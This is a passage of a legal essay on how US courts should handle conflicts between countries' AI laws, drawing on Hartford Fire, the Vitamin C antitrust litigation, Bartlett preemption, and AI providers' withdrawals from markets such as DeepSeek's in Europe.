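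Unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it behaves as if certain data had not been used, might be a cheaper way to comply. Whether it would satisfy the law depends on what the law forbids. If the law only forbids a model to repeat the private letters, a filter may be enough. If it forbids the weights to contain information from the letters, unlearning might satisfy it, but this is hard to verify, because a model that no longer repeats a letter in ordinary use may still do so after an unusual prompt or a little further training. If the law forbids the developer to train on the letters at all, unlearning comes too late, and only a model trained without them will comply.

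The order of training also matters. If a developer made the school version by adding the archive to a finished model, it could sell the earlier version in the other country. If it mixed the archive into the original training data, it would have to retrain from scratch or rely on unlearning. Developers can therefore avoid some conflicts by training on legally risky data last, though they have to guess which data will be risky.

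### When the weights are public

A developer that publishes its model's weights gives up most of these ways of varying behaviour. If it blocks downloads from one country, people elsewhere can still copy the file and pass it on. It can also write national restrictions into the licence, but it has no technical means of enforcing them on other people's computers.

Liu and colleagues point out that restrictions in the software around a model affect only the provider's own service, while restrictions in the weights are present in every copy. If a Chinese developer trained its model to avoid discussing Tiananmen, a German company that downloaded the model would get that restriction too. If a developer used a filter to obey a German rule, the downloaded model would not include the filter. The German company could add its own, such as one of OpenAI's open-weight models that read a written policy,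 but the original developer could not make it do so.

Publication also can't be reversed. Suppose Japan requires developers to publish the weights of any model they build with public money, and the United States forbids anyone to make the same weights available to Americans. Before publication, a Japanese developer with public funding faces a true conflict, because it can't release the weights to everyone else without also making them available to Americans. If the American law instead required only reasonable efforts to keep Americans out, blocking American downloads might be enough.

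After publishing the file, the developer could not obey an American order to withdraw every copy, even if Japan repealed its law. As with the zero-error rule, the order would be impossible to obey on its own. The developer could still take the file off its own website, and a court would probably expect it to do so unless Japanese law required it to keep the file there.

A US judge might also ask why the developer had published. If Japanese law had required it to, the original conflict would explain the developer's difficulty. If it had published voluntarily the week before the American law took effect, it would look more as if the developer had created the difficulty itself.

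### Single acts and rates of failure

The yes-or-no question in *Hartford Fire*, whether a company can comply with both countries' laws, works well for a single act. A company either destroys the last copy of a model or keeps it, and either publishes the weights or does not, so a judge can compare the two laws without knowing much about machine learning. The question works less well for rules about a model's answers, because a model obeys them most of the time but not always.

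Some rules of the second kind look like the first. A law might require that a model be unable to explain how to make a nerve agent. Testers can check this only by trying to get an explanation. If they make 1,000 independent attempts and all fail, then by standard statistics, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3 percent. Over 10 million similar requests, that could mean 30,000 dangerous answers. A second country might require the same model to answer such questions for its defence laboratories. A court would have to decide how many failed attempts prove that a model is "unable" to answer before it could say whether one set of weights can satisfy both laws.

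To decide whether two laws about a model's answers conflict, a court would need to compare the provider's error rate under the American law alone with its error rate under both laws. The provider would have to supply these figures, which it could get by running the same test questions under each set of rules. The laws conflict in the sense that *Hartford Fire* requires if the foreign law raises the error rate from a lawful level to an unlawful one and the provider has no workable way to lower it. A judge could make this comparison fairly easily if the statute stated how many errors it allowed. Otherwise, the judge would first have to decide what counts as compliance.

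## How a court decides what foreign law requires

Before comparing two countries' laws, a court has to establish what the foreign law requires. This was easy in *Hartford Fire*, because nobody claimed that British law required the reinsurers to act as they did. In the Vitamin C litigation, American judges took sixteen years to decide whether China had ordered four companies to fix prices or had merely allowed it.

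### The Chinese export rules

By 2001, after two price wars, four Chinese manufacturers had captured about 60 percent of the world market for vitamin C. In 1997, the Chinese government had tried to stop the price-cutting by taking control of exports. Each exporter needed a licence and a quota, and had to join the Vitamin C Subcommittee, which set a minimum price. The Subcommittee was part of a chamber of commerce that China's trade ministry supervised. A company that undercut the minimum could lose its right to export.

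China repealed these rules in March 2002, soon after it joined the World Trade Organization (WTO), and told the WTO that it "gave up export administration of ... vitamin C". But a lighter system took effect that May. Exporters sent each contract to the chamber, which checked the price against the industry's agreed minimum of $3.35 per kilogram and stamped the contract with a seal called a chop. Customs would not let the goods leave without the chop. The Subcommittee's new charter described the group as voluntary and let members resign, and nonmembers could get a chop on the same terms.

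The manufacturers also met to agree on much higher prices, with mixed success. In June 2003 they and two other producers settled on $9.20 per kilogram, but within weeks all of them were quoting less.

American buyers sued the manufacturers in 2005. The manufacturers admitted that they had fixed prices but said Chinese law had required it. The Chinese Ministry of Commerce filed a brief supporting them, which was the Chinese government's first official appearance in an American court.

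### The trial court's answer

The manufacturers wanted the trial court to accept the ministry's account as true and end the case. Judge David Trager refused in *In Re Vitamin C Antitrust Litigation* (Trager, 2008). The buyers had found a statement on the chamber's website that the companies had themselves decided to restrict exports, "without any government intervention". Trager thought the record was too ambiguous and let both sides gather more evidence.

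Judge Brian Cogan took over the case after Trager died. The manufacturers said they were caught between a rock and a hard place, but Cogan answered in *In Re Vitamin C Antitrust Litigation* (Cogan, 2011) that "there is no rock and no hard place". According to Weingarten, he relied on evidence that companies took part in the cartel voluntarily and had little to fear if they defied it. Davis Polk quotes him calling the ministry's claim a "post-hoc attempt" to protect the companies. Cogan accepted that China had encouraged the cartel, but under *Hartford Fire* encouragement alone does not create a true conflict.

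Three of the four manufacturers then settled for a total of $33.5 million. In 2013 a jury found the fourth, Hebei Welcome, and its parent company liable for $54.1 million. The jury also found that China had not "actually compelled" the agreements, according to the later Supreme Court opinion on FindLaw. After tripling the damages and allowing for the settlements and legal fees, Cogan ordered the two companies to pay $147.8 million.

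### How much a government's own account counts

The Second Circuit reversed in *In Re: Vitamin C Antitrust Litig.* (2016). It held that when a foreign government appears in a case and gives a reasonable account of its own law, an American court is "bound to defer" to it. The judges therefore read only the ministry's brief and the sources it cited. They added that Cogan's thorough treatment of the evidence would have been "entirely appropriate" if China had not appeared. On that view, an American court could reach different conclusions about whether the same Chinese rules required price-fixing, depending on whether the ministry appeared in the case.

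All nine justices rejected this approach in the Supreme Court's *Animal Science Products, Inc. v. Hebei Welcome Pharmaceutical Co* (2018). Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that a foreign government's account deserves "respectful consideration" but does not bind an American court. How much weight it deserves depends on:

- how clear, thorough and well supported it is
- its context and purpose
- how transparent the foreign legal system is
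- the role and authority of whoever is giving it
- whether it fits what the government has said before

Ginsburg relied on Rule 44.1 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Before 1966, federal courts treated foreign law as a fact that the parties had to prove. The rule made it a question of law, so a judge can consult any relevant source, including ones neither side offered, and an appeals court can decide the question afresh.

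The ministry had argued that anything less than full deference would be disrespectful. Justice Elena Kagan asked its lawyer which countries gave foreign governments that much deference, and he could not name one (Clarke 2018, *Animal Science Products, Inc. v. Hebei Welcome Pharmaceutical Co*). Donald Clarke, a specialist in Chinese law, had filed a brief on the buyers' side, but he concedes that the ministry may have been more truthful in this lawsuit than it had been to the WTO.

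The Supreme Court took no position on what Chinese law required and sent the case back.

### What the Second Circuit decided in 2021

The second time, the Second Circuit read the Chinese rules for itself and again dismissed the case, this time by two votes to one. Judge William Nardini's majority opinion rests on three choices, and making any of them differently could have changed the result.

The majority read Chinese law "at face value". The 2002 notice that created the chop system referred to "industry-wide negotiated prices" and directed the chambers to coordinate export prices and "industry self-discipline". Nardini concluded that companies therefore had to negotiate prices with one another, which the Sherman Act forbids. He considered it largely irrelevant that officials had enforced the rules inconsistently, that the penalties were mild and that the companies profited from the arrangement.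 He reasoned that comity means respecting what another country has decided to require, and that a country can require something without threatening severe punishment.

This approach makes sense because an American judge who asked how harshly China punished offenders would end up respecting harsh governments more than lenient ones. But the meaning of these rules was not obvious on their face. No text explicitly required the companies to agree on a market price, so the majority turned to minutes, charters and letters to work out what "coordinate" meant.

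Some of that evidence supports either side. In 2003 the Subcommittee's secretary general, Qiao Haili, asked the ministry for legislation defining the chambers' legal status, because he feared that otherwise "only honest fellows will follow" their rules. The majority took this as a sign that the ministry expected companies to coordinate, but it could equally mean that the chamber lacked the legal power to make them do so.

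Nardini also separated true conflict from foreign sovereign compulsion, which Cogan had treated as much the same. Compulsion is a complete defence, but it covers only what a foreign government forced a company to do by threatening substantial sanctions. In 1970 a court accepted the defence from oil companies in Venezuela, where the oil ministry closely supervised sales and could stop a company from exporting oil. In 2001 defendants relied on British and Canadian laws against obeying the American embargo on Cuba, but another court rejected the defence because prosecution under those laws was unlikely.

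A true conflict is easier to show than compulsion because it depends on what the foreign law requires, not on the likely punishment. The British and Canadian laws might well have passed that test. But a true conflict only gets the defendant to the stage where the court weighs the other factors. Nardini thought that treating the two doctrines as one would make those factors pointless. He was inclined to think that China had compelled at least part of the conduct, but he left the question open.

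The third choice concerned the right to resign. The buyers pointed out that any manufacturer could have left the Subcommittee. The majority replied that resigning would not have ended a manufacturer's duty to coordinate, because the duty applied to the whole industry, whether or not a company was a member. It added that these four had been China's only manufacturers at the end of 2001.

To decide what Chinese law required, the majority went through Ginsburg's five considerations and relied partly on the ministry's brief. The brief was coherent, although it sometimes described repealed rules as if still in force. The ministry was the highest authority on Chinese foreign trade, which counted heavily in its favour, but it was trying to save Chinese companies from a large judgment, which called for caution. The opacity of Chinese law made the ministry's explanation more useful but also harder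 to check. As for the WTO statement, the majority thought China might have been handing its controls to the chamber rather than abolishing them, and also found it plausible that China had exaggerated its reforms to the WTO.

### Weighing the other factors

After finding a true conflict, the majority went through a shortened version of the *Mannington Mills* list. The companies were Chinese and had made their agreements in China, which favoured dismissal. Harm to American buyers was foreseeable, which favoured keeping the judgment, although the majority noted that the companies had followed the ministry's priorities rather than acting independently. It was unclear whether the judgment could be enforced in China or would change Chinese policy, so that factor counted for little either way.

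The majority treated reciprocity as a strong reason for dismissal. It reasoned that if Congress ordered American exporters to fix prices and a Chinese buyer sued them in China, the United States would expect the Chinese court to accept the order as a defence. Weingarten objects that the opinion cites no Chinese law suggesting that a Chinese court would do so. That criticism is fair if reciprocity means an exchange of favours. But the majority was asking what the United States would consider fair treatment of its own companies, and a country can hold itself to that standard without a promise that the other country will do the same.

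The last factor was foreign relations. China had protested for fifteen years, and the State Department had not taken a position, which left the judges "somewhat in the dark". They treated the department's silence as a reason to give China's protests more weight. The Solicitor General, who represents the US government in the Supreme Court, had criticised the 2016 decision for giving those protests "too much weight". The majority discounted this criticism because the Solicitor General did not claim to speak for the State Department. Yet the department's Legal Adviser, Jennifer Newstead, is the first lawyer listed on the cover of a government brief in the same case, *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Petitioners*. Her name there makes the department's silence weak evidence that it wanted the buyers to lose, though it doesn't prove that the department wanted them to win.

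The majority added that the United States could still raise the matter through diplomacy or at the WTO, but neither route would have returned any money to the buyers.

### The case against the 2021 decision

Judge Richard Wesley's dissent begins with the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements between companies. A company that sets its own price does not violate the Act, even if its rivals charge the same. Wesley cited a case about rent control in Berkeley, California, in which the Supreme Court held that landlords who all obey the same city ordinance are not conspiring. A Chinese manufacturer could likewise have obeyed both countries' laws by resigning from the Subcommittee, looking up the minimum price, and charging that or more, and it could still have received its chop.

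The majority answered that a company still had a duty to coordinate after leaving the Subcommittee. Wesley noted that the ministry itself had never argued this. The ministry had conceded that companies no longer needed to be members to export, and both it and the majority described the coordination as taking place through the Subcommittee.

Wesley's other argument assumes that the companies had to agree on a price. The required price was $3.35, but they had agreed on a higher one. The chamber explained in a 2003 notice, "We put the limit on the floor prices but not the ceiling prices." Wang Qi, an executive of one of the manufacturers, testified that his company could set any price above the minimum and that nobody outside it had ordered a higher price.

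If a buyer paid $7 per kilogram and competition would have brought the price down to the legal floor of $3.35, the overcharge was $3.65, and Chinese law had required none of it. The buyers' expert had calculated damages on the assumption that China would have enforced that floor. Wesley would have upheld the judgment. At the very least, he wrote, the case should have gone back for damages based on prices above the minimum.

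This second argument is more persuasive. The majority found language about coordinating market prices as well as minimum prices, but it acknowledged that the chop system seems to have enforced only the minimum. It had to find a legal duty to agree on higher prices in a system that let each company act independently whenever talks failed, as they did in November 2002.

Weingarten considers both opinions technically plausible but sides with Wesley. He accepts that a true conflict probably existed over the minimum price. He sums up the Chinese instruction as "go forth and coordinate", but for prices above the minimum he would require a specific foreign directive requiring the conduct the defendant is being sued for.

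He also worries that, under the majority's reading, companies that want to fix prices can ask a friendly government for a vaguely worded rule telling them to cooperate, then present it to an American court as a true conflict. The government has a strong incentive to help, since its exporters collect the higher prices and foreigners pay them.

A defender of the majority could correctly reply that a country still imposes a duty when it sets an industry a goal and leaves the method to the companies. But that duty creates a conflict only if every method breaks American law, and Wesley had identified one that did not.

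### Four ways to tell a chatbot to keep quiet

AI rules are often vaguer than the Chinese notices. A statute may set only a broad standard, with the detail in a regulator's guidance, a technical standard or a private conversation between officials and a company. No court appears to have decided how to prove what such a rule requires, so this example is hypothetical.

Suppose a US statute requires chatbots to mention any official safety recall when someone asks about a product. A father in Ohio asks a foreign developer's chatbot about a car seat made in the developer's home country. The chatbot praises the seat without mentioning that the authorities have recalled it. His daughter is hurt in a crash, and he sues. The developer answers that its home law prohibited the chatbot from mentioning the recall to users anywhere in the world, so it could not make an exception for Americans.

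The home statute might set only a broad standard, such as that chatbots must "protect public confidence in national products". Read at face value, this does not require silence about recalls. The chatbot could report the recall and add that the manufacturer is offering free repairs, which might do more for public confidence than hiding it. The developer would have to show that the phrase had a narrower meaning at home, as the vitamin C manufacturers did with "self-discipline". A published decision fining another company for mentioning a recall would be good evidence of that meaning. The father would have good evidence against it if rival chatbots at home discuss recalls openly.

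The Second Circuit set aside China's enforcement record because it was asking what the law required, not how strictly officials applied it. This face-value reading is difficult with a standard this vague, because enforcement may be the only available evidence of what the law requires. A judge could sensibly use the record to interpret the words and ignore it when considering how severe the penalties are.

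A regulator might publish advice that chatbots "should avoid" discussing recalls until a ministry has confirmed them. The polite wording would not settle whether the advice is binding. The Chinese chamber had told exporters to "voluntarily convert" low prices to the agreed minimum, and the majority accepted the ministry's explanation that such language described an obligation. The developer would need to show that the regulator has the power to bind companies and treats this advice as binding, for example by refusing licences to companies that ignore it. The developer would also have to address the exception for confirmed recalls. If the ministry confirmed the car seat recall a week before the father asked, the guidance no longer advised the chatbot to avoid discussing it.

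The regulator might set a technical standard that requires each chatbot to decline at least 950 of 1,000 sensitive test questions. If 30 of the questions concern recalls, a chatbot could answer all 30, decline the other 970 and pass. The standard therefore does not require chatbots to decline questions about recalls, though declining them makes it easier to pass.

Now suppose the developer's chatbot declined 990 questions. On Wesley's reasoning, the 40 extra refusals were the developer's choice, like the part of the vitamin C price above $3.35. A court could subtract $3.35 from the price, but nobody can tell which 40 of the 990 refusals were extra. A court would do better to ask whether the chatbot could have passed the official test while telling users about recalls. The developer can find out by instructing a copy to report recalls and running the test on it. If the copy fails however the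 engineers adjust it, the developer has strong evidence of a conflict.

Under Rule 44.1, the meaning of the standard is a question of law, which an appeals court can decide afresh. The rule does not cover whether a particular model can meet the standard while mentioning recalls. That is a question of fact, and an appeals court would normally defer to the trial court's finding.

An official might give a company a private instruction by telephone. In the Vitamin C case, the manufacturers' expert on Chinese law, Shen Sibao, testified that officials can impose requirements orally, "including telephone calls", and that these bind companies just as much as written law. Clarke observes that this makes Chinese law a set of commands from superiors, which is not how China likes to present it. If Shen was right, an American court that looked only at published texts would miss real obligations.

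An order given by phone is also easy to invent after a lawsuit begins. The most convincing evidence would be records from the day of the call, such as a note of what the official said, a message relaying the order to the engineers and a change to the chatbot's instructions. A letter from the regulator confirming the order would help, though a judge would ask why the regulator had never mentioned it before.

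The developer might not be able to produce these records. In 2008 the Chinese ministry told the court that the manufacturers had obeyed its rules, but it opposed giving the buyers confidential documents that one manufacturer had exchanged with the government. It also didn't let any of its officials testify. An AI developer in China would also need approval under the Data Security Law to produce such records, so the Chinese government could prevent it from proving what the government had ordered.

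For any of these rules, a statement from the home government would carry some weight but would rarely be enough by itself. Cleary Gottlieb's *Second Circuit Dismisses Antitrust Claims Against Chinese Pharmaceutical Companies* (2021) advises companies to support it with independent experts, the text of the rules, judgments of the country's own courts and official statements made outside the lawsuit. But if the home government had assured trading partners that its AI guidance was voluntary, the father's lawyers would use that assurance against the company, just as the vitamin C buyers used the WTO statement.

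### When the provider chose the behaviour first

Suppose the developer had kept recalls out of its chatbot's answers from the start because manufacturers bought advertising from it. A year later, its home country began to license chatbots. The developer filed a description of how its chatbot discussed products, including the omission of recalls, and the regulator approved the description.

By itself, a regulator's approval of a feature in an AI model only permits that feature. An expert for the buyers in Trager's case had explained that an organisation in China needs official permission to exist, so even a cartel that companies had formed for their own reasons would have government approval. Trager concluded in 2008 that it was hard to tell such a cartel from one the government had ordered. Licensing makes it similarly hard to tell which features of an AI model the government requires, because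 the regulator approves every feature in the file, including those it doesn't care about.

A court could ask whether the regulator would also have approved a version of the chatbot that reported recalls. If so, home law did not require the silence. Rival chatbots' licences or earlier drafts of the application might show this. A draft in which the regulator had crossed out a sentence about recalls would be stronger evidence than a later letter saying that it had always wanted them left out. The chatbot's answers would not help, because they would look the same whether the developer left out recalls because of an order or because of an advertiser.

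A licence can also turn a company's choice into a duty, for example by requiring the developer to run the chatbot exactly as described until the regulator approves a change. Adding recalls without permission would then break home law. On the Second Circuit's approach this could be a true conflict even though the developer wrote the description, because the majority did not count it against the companies that the vitamin C rules suited them. Wesley would presumably ask whether the developer could have avoided the conflict lawfully. If the regulator approves most changes within a week, the developer could have applied for one and then obeyed both laws. The EU's General Court reasoned similarly about Nuctech, which had not claimed to have asked for Chinese approval.

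The dates matter too. The developer chose to stay silent before the licence took effect, and a later true conflict would not excuse that. The conflict would also end when the rule did. The vitamin C complaint covered conduct up to December 2008, but China told the WTO that it had repealed the chop system in May of that year. Because a chatbot's instructions can change several times a month, the developer would need to know which version was in use when the chatbot answered the father and which rules were in force that day.

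The hardest case for a court is one in which the developer asked for the foreign rule. Mondaq's *District Court Denies Motion for Summary Judgment in Groundbreaking Decision* quotes Cogan's view that a foreign government's claim of compulsion needs "a more careful scrutiny" when the compulsion serves the defendant's own interests. The 2021 majority did not apply that scrutiny when deciding whether there was a conflict, so a developer that had lobbied for a rule requiring silence might still show a conflict. It should do worse at the weighing stage. The vitamin C companies benefited there from the finding that they had not acted independently, and a court could hardly find the same of a company that had drafted its own orders.

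A developer that really objects to the rule can ask its regulator for permission to mention recalls to Americans. The vitamin C manufacturers never asked China to bring its export rules into line with American law, and the majority gave this as one reason for not deciding whether they could claim compulsion. A written refusal would help the developer with both defences, because it would show what the rule required in this case and that the developer had tried to obey American law.

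## Whether leaving a country or building a second model counts as complying

A French provider whose home law requires it to keep every conversation can't also obey a US statute that forbids keeping conversations with American children. But it could block American users. It would then have no American conversations to keep and would break neither law.

If blocking a country's users counts as complying with its law, almost no AI provider could show a true conflict under *Hartford Fire*. Most national AI laws bind a foreign provider because it serves people in the country, so the provider can usually escape one of two contradictory laws by leaving. Souter did not need to consider whether leaving counts, because the London reinsurers could have changed their terms and kept selling to Americans. The Second Circuit found a true conflict in the vitamin C case even though the Chinese manufacturers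 could presumably have stopped exporting to the United States, so it seems to have assumed that they did not have to stop.

### The case for counting withdrawal

A company that enters a foreign market usually does so by choice and can read the local laws first. If an American court excused the French provider, the provider could keep American children's conversations while its American competitors could not. Congress probably did not want foreign companies to have that advantage.

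Regulators sometimes offer withdrawal as a way to comply. In May 2025, Berlin's data protection authority gave the Chinese developer DeepSeek three choices, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek faces possible removal from German app stores*. DeepSeek could meet the EU's conditions for sending personal data to China, stop sending the data, or remove its app from German app stores.

Leaving a market, or keeping only a small share of it, doesn't have to ruin a company. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's downloads rose 960 percent in the nine months after it released its R1 model in January 2025, even though regulation helped keep its share of Western markets low. The paper cites Microsoft research that put DeepSeek's market share at 89 percent in China and 43 percent in Russia. But DeepSeek had an enormous home market, and a Norwegian developer that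 lost its American users might not survive.

### The case against

If the court tells the French provider to leave, American law applies just as it would if France had no law on the subject. That is a strange result for a test that is supposed to express respect between countries. Americans also lose the service, though possibly neither legislature wanted that.

Telling a provider to leave a country is harder to defend when the provider is American. Suppose a US statute requires an American company to keep all its users' conversations, and French law forbids it to keep those of French users. A US court that told the company to leave France would be protecting an American record-keeping rule by depriving people in France of the service, though they had no say in the rule.

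Counting withdrawal as compliance also affects how companies behave. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, argues that governments and companies will have to trade off the risks of regulatory arbitrage, in which companies exploit differences between countries' rules, and fragmentation. Providers have more reason to settle under lenient laws if courts excuse foreign providers easily, but if courts always tell them to leave, each country may end up with a different set of models.

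### The painkiller that Mutual could have stopped selling

American courts have faced the same question in disputes between federal and state law. Under preemption, federal law overrides a state law if a company cannot comply with both. In *Mutual Pharmaceutical Co., Inc. v. Bartlett* (2013), the US Supreme Court had to decide whether a company can comply with both by no longer selling its product.

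Karen Bartlett took sulindac, a generic painkiller made by Mutual Pharmaceutical, for shoulder pain. A rare reaction damaged more than 60 percent of her skin and left her nearly blind. A jury awarded her over $21 million under New Hampshire law, which required manufacturers to make their products reasonably safe. Mutual could have met that duty by changing the drug or strengthening its warnings, but federal law forbade generic manufacturers to do either on their own, and the drug's chemistry was too simple to change anyway. The federal appeals court in Boston upheld the award, reasoning that Mutual could have obeyed both laws by not making sulindac.

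The Supreme Court reversed, 5–4. Justice Alito wrote that a company trying to obey both laws "is not required to cease acting altogether". Otherwise, he reasoned, courts would almost never find compliance impossible. He cited an old hypothetical in which federal rules forbid selling avocados with more than 7 percent oil and California excludes those with less than 8 percent. A grower could obey both rules by keeping its avocados out of California, but the Court had still treated compliance with both as impossible. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a guide for Congress, accordingly explains that "impossible" is not meant literally in these cases.

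The *Hartford Fire* test also depends on whether a person can comply with both laws, so a court could borrow this reading of "impossible". Under that reading, the French provider would face a true conflict even though it could leave the United States.

In *Bartlett*, the plaintiff's lawyers tried to distinguish a duty to improve a label from a duty not to sell a badly labelled drug, but Alito called the difference "purely semantic". Similarly, a US statute that forbids offering an untested model is hard to distinguish from one that requires providers to test their models. If Norwegian law forbids the test, a Norwegian provider would face a conflict under either wording.

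Alito left open the possibility of a different result when a state directly prohibits a product. If the United States banned chatbots that diagnose illnesses, a provider could comply by withdrawing its chatbot. It could hardly claim that compliance was impossible unless another country required it to keep offering diagnoses to Americans.

### Why the comparison is imperfect

Preemption rests on the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, which makes federal law superior to state law. No such clause ranks American and French law. Congress had also set up a single approval system for drugs sold nationwide. Justice Sotomayor, dissenting, accused the majority of assuming that federal approval gave Mutual a right to sell its drug free from state liability, which the majority denied. A foreign AI provider has an even weaker claim to such a right, because no authority above both countries has approved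 its model.

The consequences differ too. Bartlett lost her $21 million once the Court found impossibility, but a true conflict only takes the defendant to the weighing stage, at least in courts that follow the two-step approach. This is a good reason to be more generous about what counts as a conflict. A judge can accept that the French provider faces contradictory laws and then consider, along with the other factors, how easily it could leave.

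Justice Breyer, dissenting, thought Mutual could literally comply by leaving New Hampshire or paying damages, but he would still have set aside the state law if losing the drug there seriously undercut the purposes of federal law. He saw no convincing evidence that it would. Applied to comity, his approach resembles the wider definition of conflict that the US government proposed in *Hartford Fire*. A French provider's departure from America would hardly affect France's record-keeping policy, but it might undercut a French policy of supplying medical chatbots to patients abroad.

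Another part of preemption law fits comity less well. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), the Supreme Court held that drug companies did not have to ask federal regulators for help in changing a label before claiming impossibility. That rule makes sense when both sets of rules belong to one legal system. A judge considering a foreign law has more reason to expect a company to request an exemption, since a written refusal is useful evidence.

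### Products that companies have withheld

AI companies keep products out of some countries, but seldom because two laws contradict each other. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11 percent of them in the EU and 7 percent in the UK. Meta had the highest EU rate, about 26 percent.

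GovAI tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases mainly to regulation, especially data protection law. It found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any, but the researchers warned that enforcement of the act could create barriers later (Figueiredo 2026, *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*). In most of these cases, one law made a launch expensive or risky. American law did not require Meta to train its models on Europeans' personal data, for example, so the *Hartford Fire* test would not have helped Meta.

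Companies may also have tactical reasons to stay away. In 2024, Google launched AI-written search summaries in the United States but kept them out of Europe. According to the think tank CEPA, many European policymakers suspected at the time that technology companies were delaying products to make a political point. The companies said they were being prudent. If a provider claims that a law forced it to leave, a judge should therefore check whether its competitors stayed.

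Some developers use licences to exclude countries. Meta's licence for its Llama 4 models gives no rights to people who live in the EU or to companies based there, but it lets them use products that others build with the models. Tencent's licence for its video model HunyuanVideo excludes the EU, the UK and South Korea. Both companies have published the weights, so how well these exclusions work depends largely on whether users obey them.

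Other publishers tell users to comply. For *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) searched more than four million descriptions of models, datasets and applications on Hugging Face. Few mentioned the AI Act, and those that did mostly stated who was responsible for compliance rather than how to comply. A developer that makes its users responsible is still in the European market.

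In June 2026, Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users after the US government told it to stop foreign nationals from using them, according to IT之家's *欧盟评估美国AI出口管制，要求不歧视伙伴* (2026), which cites Reuters. Anthropic may have gone further than the order required because blocking foreign internet addresses would not have excluded foreigners living in America. The US government later lifted the restrictions, according to 虎嗅网's *欧盟的“有条件需要* (2026).

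Leaving a country suddenly could itself break a law. Suppose France required AI providers to give hospitals six months' notice before ending a service, and the United States ordered a provider to cut off foreign users that night. The provider would face a true conflict, and withdrawing from France would not resolve it, because French law would forbid leaving without notice.

### What counts as having left

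Removing an app from a country's app stores may not be enough to satisfy its regulators. On 28 January 2025 the Italian data protection authority asked DeepSeek how it handled personal data. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had removed its app from Italian app stores, had never planned to enter the Italian market, and was not subject to the GDPR. The authority found that Italians could still use the website and that people who had already registered still had access. On 30 January it prohibited DeepSeek from processing Italian users' data. Christakis and Raj found that the ban was still in force a year later.

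An EU-wide order against DeepSeek is harder to confirm. The introduction to 观察者网's *中国AI出海，要避免四个误区，两条腿走路* (2026), an interview with a Chinese lawyer, says the EU had ordered DeepSeek's removal from app stores over its data transfers, but it names no authority, date or document. No EU institution appears to have published such an order.

The official measures came from national or regional authorities. The Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information (2025) offered DeepSeek three options and, when it took none, declared its transfers of user data to China unlawful. The Commissioner also reported the app to Apple and Google under the EU's Digital Services Act, leaving them to decide whether to remove it. Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* argues that this use of the Act is legally shaky.

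Blocking a whole country may not satisfy that country's regulator. Ofcom fined an American suicide forum £950,000 under the Online Safety Act and maintained the fine after the forum had blocked British users. It then told the forum to prohibit them in its terms of service as well. The forum refused, according to *Ofcom Snatches Defeat From the Jaws of Victory on the SaSu Case* by Byrne, who represents the forum and calls the demand gratuitous.

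Byrne's account is one-sided. Terms that exclude British users could give a forum grounds to close the accounts of people who evade the block. The fine presumably covered the period before the block was complete, and a company that leaves a country can still owe penalties for what it did there. But Ofcom had suspended its inquiry into Kiwi Farms after the site blocked British users, so a provider cannot easily predict how much it must do to leave.

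### How expensive is impossible?

The cost of complying for a provider that wants to stay in a country depends on whether it needs a filter, a fine-tuned copy or a second model.

Suppose a foreign provider earns $40 million a year from American users and spends $10 million on the computing that serves them. If a filter took 16 percent of all computing, the top figure OpenAI reported for its safety reasoning, it would add about $1.9 million and bring the total to $11.9 million. For a fine-tuned copy, assume $4 million a year for training, testing and updates.

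Estimates of the cost of a second model vary enormously. Christakis and Raj report DeepSeek's claim that it trained its model for $5.6 million, compared with the hundreds of millions that Western competitors typically invested. The two figures may not cover the same things, and both date from early 2025. DeepSeek's figure leaves out earlier research and experiments, but a provider building a second version of its own model wouldn't need to repeat most of that work. The table uses $300 million for the expensive case.

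| How the provider complies | Extra cost in the first year | Share of American revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | $1.9 million | 5 percent |
| Fine-tuned copy | $4 million | 10 percent |
| Second model at DeepSeek's reported cost | $5.6 million | 14 percent |
| Second frontier model | $300 million | 750 percent |

With a reasonable profit margin, the provider could afford any of the first three options. But if American law prohibited any model trained on data that the provider's home law required it to use, only building a second model would let it comply with both laws.

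No sensible company would spend $300 million on a second model to keep $40 million in annual revenue, so it would leave the American market. If the court does not count leaving as compliance, it should not count building a second model either when the expense would force the provider to leave. If leaving does count, the price of the second model hardly matters, because the provider can comply for much less by blocking American users.

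Existing authority gives this argument only modest support. In the Restatement's bookkeeping example, the cost of keeping a second set of accounts does not create a conflict. The *Bartlett* majority found redesign impossible because of law and chemistry, not expense. A cautious lawyer would therefore assume that building a second model still counts as compliance, even if it is expensive.

A test based on cost would also treat companies differently under the same two laws. A competitor with $2 billion in American revenue could pay for the second model and would have no conflict. The provider could also influence the result by designing its system to make separate versions expensive. A judge should ask whether a smaller model would serve Americans adequately. DeepSeek's figure suggests that a capable model does not always cost hundreds of millions of dollars, though a provider might reasonably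 object to offering Americans an inferior product.

A provider might have to suspend its American service while it trains a new model, and DeepSeek said its training took two months. A court could more fairly expect a temporary suspension than a permanent departure. GovAI found that Anthropic released the web version of Claude 3 Opus in the EU 71 days after the American launch, and DeepSeek resumed its service in South Korea within ten weeks of working with the regulator there.

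### When others carry the output into the country

Leaving a country helps a provider only if the law depends on what the provider itself does there. The Chicago recruitment firm has no European customers to drop or European service to block. It falls under the AI Act because its client forwarded a ranking to Paris.

Suppose a US statute required hiring systems to estimate each applicant's race so that auditors could look for discrimination, and EU law prohibited systems that did this. The Chicago firm could forbid its clients to use the rankings in Europe, just as Tencent's licence prohibits the use of HunyuanVideo's output in the excluded countries. Such a clause would be good evidence that the firm did not intend European use, which would matter if regulators followed the narrower wording of the act's recital. But a client could ignore the clause, and the article itself does not mention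 intention.

If regulators applied the article literally, the firm could be sure of obeying both laws only if it stopped selling rankings altogether, even in Chicago. That goes well beyond leaving Europe, so the firm has a better claim to a true conflict than the French provider. It would probably still lose at the weighing stage in a US court, because the firm, its client and the applicants are all American and the only link to Europe is a forwarded document.

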